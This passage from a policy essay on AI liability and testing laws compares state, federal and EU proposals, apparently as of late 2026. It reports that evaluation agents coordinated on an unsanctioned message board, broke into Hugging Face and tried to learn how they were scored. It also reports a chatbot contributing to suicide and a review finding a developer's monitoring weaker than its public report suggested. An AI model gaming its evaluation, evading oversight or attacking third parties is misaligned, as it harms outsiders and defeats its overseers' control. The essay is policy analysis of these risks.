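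Munis reports that SB 3261 would also hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. HB 4705 has no such provision. It would require large chatbot providers to assess those risks and report child safety incidents. Violations would carry penalties of up to $50,000 each, which only the Attorney General could collect. A child's family would have only the claims already available under tort law.

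SB 3444 stalled in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists a committee deadline of March 27, which the Senate extended three times. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started, without a recorded vote on it. Edly-Allen's proposal moved forward as SB 315. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Nine days later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as progress toward a common national baseline.

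### Three incidents under four versions of the exchange

These forms of protection are easier to compare when applied to particular injuries. In each incident below, suppose that the developer was careless, but not reckless or grossly negligent, and had met each proposal's conditions as far as it could. This means that it had a valid certificate under Ball's framework and SB 813, and had published its protocol and transparency report under SB 3444.

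| Incident | Ball's framework | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, May 2025 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user releases a pathogen with a model's help, killing 300 people | Protected | Protected | Presumption of reasonable care | Protected |
| A developer's own agents break into another company during a test | Not protected | Protected only if the model is already certified and the loss counts as property damage | Presumption only if the model is already certified | Not protected below $1 billion in damage; unclear above it |
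| A chatbot contributes to its user's suicide | Probably not protected | Protected | Presumption of reasonable care | Not protected |

#### A pathogen

The families of the 300 victims could sue the person who released the pathogen, but that person probably wouldn't have enough money to pay them. Their chances against the developer depend on how careless they can prove it was. Under the May version of SB 813, evidence of ordinary carelessness could overcome the presumption. Under Ball's framework, they would have to prove gross negligence, recklessness or deceit. SB 3444 would require recklessness or intent, and the March version of SB 813 would require intentional misconduct. An engineer's warning that the model could help someone make a pathogen might therefore win the case under the first three proposals but would be almost useless under the March version of SB 813.

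If the pathogen killed or seriously injured only 60 people, the developer would lose its protection under SB 3444, and the other three results would stay the same. SB 3444 protects developers only from lawsuits over the largest disasters, whereas Ball proposed his optional damage limit because he thought a legislature might want to allow those lawsuits.

SB 813's reliance on the date of injury would also cause a problem in an epidemic, because people might keep falling ill for months. If the certificate lapsed partway through, the March version would have blocked claims by people who fell ill before the lapse and allowed claims by those who fell ill after it, even though the developer had been equally careless toward all of them.

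#### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, California's frontier safety law, did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

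If Hugging Face sued a developer in OpenAI's position, Ball's safe harbor would not apply because no outsider had misused the model. Either version of SB 813 could have applied without misuse, but only if the model already had a certificate on the day of the break-in, and a model still in testing might not have one. The March version also covered only claims for personal injury and property damage. A company that spends weeks investigating an intrusion and rebuilding its systems loses money, but a court might not consider that property damage. The court might also not allow an ordinary negligence claim for such losses, in which case the developer would not need special protection.

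SB 3444 would apply only if the damage reached $1 billion. Apart from that threshold, the facts fit its definition of a critical harm quite well, since the agents acted on their own and a human who broke into the same computers would probably have committed a crime. But the publication conditions don't suit a model still in testing, because they require the developer to have followed its protocol before release and published a report at release. The developer might instead rely on the exemption for models that do not differ materially from one it has already evaluated. HB 4705 directly addresses the risk from unreleased models by requiring large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

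A lawsuit could also have a basis other than Hugging Face's losses. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

#### One death

A chatbot's part in a single death is the most familiar of the three incidents. California's "Adam's Law" is named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT, as Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Under SB 3444, a family like his would keep all its current claims, because one death is far below the bill's threshold. The family would probably keep them under Ball's framework too.

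The March version of SB 813 would have barred the family's claim if the model had a valid certificate. Certifiers would have had to address "malign persuasion," which they might have stretched to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but the bill didn't require them to address suicide. A developer could therefore have earned its certificate by guarding against bioweapons and used it to defeat a lawsuit about a suicide. The May version would have given the developer only a presumption of reasonable care, which the family might have overcome with the chat logs or the company's records.

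The result under Ball's framework changes if the user kills someone else. Transformer reports that the family of a school shooting victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT told the shooter how to use firearms and when an attack would cause the most casualties. If that is true, the shooter misused the chatbot, and Ball's safe harbor would probably bar the family's claim against a certified developer unless the developer had been grossly negligent or worse. SB 3444 would not bar the claim however many people the shooter killed, because a gun is not one of the weapons the bill lists and a person carried out the attack.

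## Testing and disclosure required by law

A testing mandate leaves the claims of all these families alone. What it demands of the developer varies a great deal from one law to another. A law that people call a mandate may require the developer:

- to publish how it tests its models, usually with a summary of the results
- to carry out tests that meet a standard somebody else has set
- to let an independent auditor check its work
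- to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model.

Suppose a developer publishes a plan to run one multiple-choice test about viruses and nothing else. The developer can satisfy a duty to publish by describing that test, running it and reporting the score. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its plan would have to pass it. A duty to run state-of-the-art tests would require the developer to do more, though it might still be free to release the model whatever the results. Under an approval rule, the developer could not release the model until an official was satisfied.

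As of December 2026, three U.S. states have enacted laws requiring frontier AI developers to make public disclosures, and one of them, Illinois, has also mandated an outside audit. The European Union requires developers to test their models. No U.S. statute requires developers to get approval for their models, although bills in Congress would.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislators started with a demanding bill, SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological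 weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

SB 1047 would have let developers decide for themselves whether a model's risk was unreasonable, without requiring approval, but the Attorney General could have sued a developer that decided badly. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. Those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

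Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by cost and size, when a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

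The complaint about size probably does not fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that had the same 10^26 threshold but required less of the developers above it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted developer liability among SB 1047's most controversial provisions and described the transparency bills that followed as partly a response to that controversy.

### California's SB 53

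After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the final text. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework that covers how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it uses outside testers. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it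 uses internally. A smaller company that crosses only the computing threshold must publish a simpler report, with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

SB 53 sets no standard for the tests, but it requires a large developer to publish its own framework and comply with it. A developer that commits to a test in its framework and then skips it breaks the law. However, the developer can change that commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

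Some other provisions may matter as much as the reports. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on serious risks can take their concerns to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. If the danger was grave enough, the engineer who warned in writing about the worm might have been able to report it there before anyone was hurt.

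The definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A pathogen that a user makes with a model's help clearly meets the definition. The worm probably does not, even if it does $2 billion in damage, because a criminal built and released it. A developer could leave that sort of misuse out of its framework, although the owner of the damaged machines could still sue.

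SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, which is partly why the law did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Legislators had scaled back the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it had argued for a stronger version.

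### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly softened, though mostly after the legislature had passed it. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

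The maximum fines also fell from the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq gives the new figures from Hochul's announcement as $1 million and $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a flat cap of $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, so the state could require more of developers later without a new statute. California has no equivalent, and its legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered.

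Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires more than the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) details how closely its definitions, thresholds and structure follow those laws. Its main addition is that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

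The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with a plan that the developer largely wrote itself. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a yearly audit of compliance with the act. Such an audit could catch a company that disbanded the monitoring team it had promised to keep, but it would be less useful against a company that had promised very little.

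SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing negligence and product liability claims in place, so the title of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* is slightly misleading. The family of someone killed by a model-assisted pathogen can still bring a negligence claim, and may have an audit report to use as evidence. Under SB 3444, they would have lost that claim if the attack was large enough.

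SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the U.S. AI market, enough to set something like a national standard. Large developers are unlikely to write a separate safety framework for the other states.

### The European Union

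The EU's AI Act requires developers to test some models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

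A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains the act's requirements in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A worm that a criminal builds with a model's help is a cyberattack risk, so a developer that can ignore it under SB 53 should be testing for it in Europe. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They send the full results to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

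These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission kept these rules, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a companion proposal on lawsuits, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. This presumption was rebuttable, like the one in SB 813, but it would have helped the injured person rather than the developer.

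The withdrawal did not protect developers from lawsuits. Europeans can still sue under national law, and a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, imposes strict liability for defects in products sold from December 9, 2026. Europe has both a mandate and ordinary liability, which is becoming somewhat stricter for defective products.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part and provided the information the program requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Because release depends on taking part, a developer that cooperated could apparently release a model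 even if it did badly in testing. The two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Under that draft, auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have inspected frontier developers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. In July 2026 they turned it into the shorter FRONTIER Act. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, lists three sponsors from each party. That version of the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports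 and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills in Congress as of early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

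- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on private verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards.

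SAFE would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face might have had a much simpler case under that rule than under ordinary negligence. Developers would therefore have to test and would face more liability, rather than receiving liability protection in exchange for testing. SAFE would also let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem.

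In September, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. They had not published any text.

Meanwhile, the White House has opted for voluntary pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges are not a mandate, since breaking them does not violate a testing law. They also differ from conditional liability protection because companies get no legal protection for keeping them.

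### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

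The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

Under the idea discussed in the Senate talks, the government would block the model and the developer could challenge the decision in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to ask a judge before blocking the model, so people could keep using it while the two sides argued about whether it was dangerous, unless the government won a quick temporary order.

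The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and SB 315, so the draft surprised safety advocates and made some of them furious. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said it made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that evaluators would not need a license, so they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Ball had tried to prevent this by having all of a lenient certifier's clients lose their protection together. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Given how much state law it would displace, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

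Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record. The promised rewrite does not clearly address the complaint about blocking models, which was at least as serious.

| Law or bill | Strongest duty | What could stop a release | Status, December 2026 |
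|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Tests and outside audit | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish, and follow own plan | The developer's own plan | In force |
| RAISE Act | Publish, and follow own plan | The developer's own plan | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Outside audit of compliance | The developer's own plan | Starts January 2027, audits January 2028 |
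| EU AI Act | State-of-the-art tests | Commission can restrict sale | Enforceable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025 text) | Government testing | Refusing to take part | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification | Government order | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval | No approval, no release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing to binding standards | Government order | Discussion draft |
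| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluation | Court order | Under revision |

### Do the rules go out of date?

Critics of mandates often argue that a statute about AI will be obsolete before anyone can enforce it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with", and that freezing a perfect set of rules in place would not work. SB 53 is decent evidence for his view, since it missed the Hugging Face break-in when it had been in force for only about six months.

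Freedman was praising the FRONTIER Act, so his complaint is about fixed rules, not all mandates. Legislators have mostly responded by keeping details that change quickly out of the statute. California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and has a state department recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's new office can write rules. Better drafting would also help. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act's definition of a critical safety incident did not require that anyone had been harmed.

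SB 53 doesn't require any particular testing method, so it can survive a change in methods, but it also does less at first than a law that required specific tests would. Such a law would need more updating, and it is still unclear whether regulators can manage that. New York's office may be the first real test of this in the United States.

### Who would check the work?

A regulator can enforce a testing rule only if it can tell a good test from a bad one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for developers to pass an assessment before release would constrain them only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. If the agency lacked the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, it would have to either delay models needlessly or approve them without proper review.

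But there are only about five frontier developers to assess, so the job is small, although qualified inspectors are hard to hire. The same analysis suggests that government assessments might be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. FRONTIER and MONITOR would hire private auditors, but the government would still need people who can judge which auditors are competent. The slowness of agencies is also a main argument for using private certifiers under the exchange.

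### A million dollars

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum European fine for the larger company would be $600 million.

The developer in the earlier example would find testing worthwhile only if it faced an expected fine of more than $1 million. If a single fine is capped at $1 million, the expected fine will be lower than that, because the state will not catch and penalize every violation. The developer therefore skips the tests and pays the occasional fine.

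In practice a developer would risk more than the fine for one violation. A developer that skips a promised test and then reports that it ran the test has probably committed two violations, and Illinois can seek $3 million for a repeat. The publicity might hurt the developer more than the fines. An injured person could also use the violation in court, which would raise the developer's expected damages. Still, legislators who wanted the penalty itself to change a large company's behavior would have to set it much higher, or tie it to revenue, as the EU does, or to training costs, as SB 1047 would have.

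### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The hardest objection for supporters of mandates to answer is that the required tests might not show whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good case to examine because it is far more thorough than SB 53 requires. Its listed limitations include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities and recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

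On October 20, METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

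This matters a lot for a testing law, because safety that depends on limited capabilities doesn't last as models improve. If next year's model is much more capable, Anthropic could repeat the same tests, get similar results and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A duty to publish guarantees access only to the public version, and someone who relied on it would probably have thought too highly of the monitoring, which is an argument for outside audits. The review was fairly light, though, and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

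METR got more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

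Companies will raise the same concern about confidentiality under a mandate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, an industry group, complaining that audits and data sharing under the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk. To protect those secrets, a statute could let auditors give the full evidence to a regulator and publish only a redacted version. SB 53 already does something like this for summaries of internal risks.

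Required tests can still expose a dangerous model, and an outside reviewer can notice that a company's evidence is weaker than it looks. But the limits of current evidence make an approval rule hard to design. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, the evidence might not be good enough to release anything much more capable than the July models. If the government had to prove imminent danger, as in Anthropic's draft, a finding like METR's would fall far short of the standard for blocking a release, because being unable to rule out a catastrophe is not evidence that one is imminent.

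## Lawsuits, rules or both: what tort scholars argue

If required tests cannot show that a model is safe, a legislature might do better to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to prevent it. Economists have studied the choice between rules and liability for decades, looking at pollution, fires and other dangers.

### Shavell's test

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better:

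- whether the companies creating the risk know more about it than the regulator does
- whether those companies could pay for all the harm they might cause
- whether they might escape a lawsuit altogether
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell thought that knowledge and running costs usually favor liability, while the other two favor regulation.

A company that understands its own risks will choose sensible precautions if it has to pay for the harm it causes, whereas a regulator who knows less will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which is a reason to favor liability for AI too. But developers don't yet understand some of the worst risks well, and fear of lawsuits may discourage them from learning more. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a written record of a risk can later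 help a plaintiff prove negligence. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI because a few companies have so much of the expertise that society has to rely on them to discover the dangers. A legal duty to investigate and report would counteract this disincentive, and a regulator needs much less knowledge to enforce that duty than to decide which safeguards a model should have.

One reason to prefer regulation for the largest harms is that companies may be unable to pay for them. If a $10 billion judgment would bankrupt a company, a $1 trillion judgment would cost it no more, so liability gives it no additional reason to guard against the larger harm.

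The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. The family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot can read the chat logs, but the victim of a stolen bank login may never learn that AI was involved. When many people in many states each suffer a small harm, none of them may have enough reason to sue. This makes the case for regulation stronger for much user misuse than for harms that leave a clear record.

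A lawsuit costs nothing until somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to watch every company all the time. That saving matters when the alternative is watching millions of drivers, but not much when there are only about five frontier developers to watch. Suing those developers would also be expensive. Ramakrishnan expects some plaintiffs to struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent testers used to work at the big developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

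The test therefore favors rules for disasters and for misuse that victims can't trace, and lawsuits for smaller harms that leave good evidence. Shavell concluded that a complete solution would use both, in proportions that depend on the activity.

### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Two 2024 articles in the legal publication Lawfare drew opposite conclusions from much the same considerations. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in May that tort law should fill the gap until regulation arrives and support it afterwards. In August, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main policy, with other policies used where it fails.

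Van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in lawsuits. A court judges each case after the harm, so nobody has to keep updating rules as the technology changes. Companies would also find it harder to influence dozens of courts than a single agency. But they think even perfectly designed liability rules would deter too little. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill unfair. Some harms, such as interference in an election, don't injure anyone in a way that courts compensate.

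They also worry about overconfident developers. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Liability might have a similar effect, because each developer responds to its own estimate of the danger, and the one that most underestimates it would release models most eagerly. A rule requiring the same basic precautions of every company would apply however safe each company believes its models are.

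Weil observes that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of a powerful model while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality and usually recommend making whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax suits greenhouse gases because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide can be roughly measured, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. With AI, Weil thinks, nobody can measure in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, but people can often trace the resulting harm to a particular system. He would therefore make developers pay after harm occurs instead of taxing the risk. He is probably right that AI harms will be easier to trace than climate damage, but they could still be hard to trace.

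He has answers to most of the objections:

- For harms too large to pay for, courts could award extra damages in smaller cases that might easily have become catastrophes.
- For slow courts, legislators could write the liability rules in advance, since a developer's expectation of having to pay is what changes its behavior.
- For overconfident developers, the law could require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

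Under the insurance requirement, a developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release its model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. It is close to an approval rule in which insurers do the approving. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price risks this uncertain.

The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would discourage valuable models, because developers pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidize the benefits directly than let companies impose risks on strangers. He also argues that regulators would set some rules too strictly and others too loosely, so rules would hold back at least as much innovation as liability for the same reduction in risk. In his view, rules can make companies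 adopt known precautions but are bad at making them look for new ones. This is one of his better arguments, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

Weil also argues that a jury can estimate a model's risk better than a regulator can, because by the time of the trial the model has failed and the jury can learn from how it failed. But this estimate comes too late for the first victims, and it protects later ones only if developers change their behavior in response to the verdict or in anticipation of it.

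### What Weil concedes

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that some catastrophic risks may not cause smaller accidents first, which would leave courts with no cases in which to award the extra damages he proposes. Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability laws, and an injured American might then struggle to collect a judgment from a company with few assets in the United States.

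Some chains of events are too long to support a lawsuit. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a rival learns enough from them to nearly catch up with the leading company. The leader rushes its next release, which hurts someone. The developer that published the weights contributed to the injury, but no court would make it pay. Weil thinks this may justify directly regulating the release of model weights. He would also consider security rules and government help against foreign intelligence services, because a company may be unable to keep them out even if it is liable for what they do with a stolen model.

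Liability wouldn't produce enough safety research, because other companies can use a discovery without paying for it. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage more research. Many governments are also immune from lawsuits, so liability would have little influence on officials who use AI, or on a developer that the government had taken over.

After these concessions, the dispute is mainly about which policy to rely on most. Ramakrishnan has moved further toward regulation since September 2024, when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on torts instead. In 2026 he wrote that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging" and that it was urgent to regulate before harm occurs.

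Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer has to be. Weil, who has proposed changes to the law, doesn't think existing law is enough (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Just Security, 2026).

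### Negligence or strict liability

Weil's plan depends on strict liability. Under negligence, a developer only has to take precautions that a court would consider reasonable, usually established ones, so it gains little by inventing better precautions. In a 2026 paper, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, he adds that some models may cause harm in ways that current science can't predict or prevent. In those cases, a plaintiff can't identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

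Weil (2025) thinks product liability would protect victims only slightly better than negligence does. In testimony on a Rhode Island bill, he explained that a product's design is defective only if the company could have made it safer without giving up too much in price, performance or durability.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could reason the same way about a model that its developer couldn't control. This is a good answer on the law, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the risk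 was unreasonable, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

He also thinks that a general rule of strict liability would penalize developers for making useful models. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, the developer would have to pay simply because the teaching enabled the theft. Faced with many such claims, the developer might restrict the teaching for everyone.

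He would rather have courts change negligence law in two ways. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. Developers would also owe a duty to prevent financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it. At present, a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent might have no negligence claim. Both changes would help a company like Hugging Face, whose losses from a break-in would be mainly financial.

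### Rules and lawsuits together

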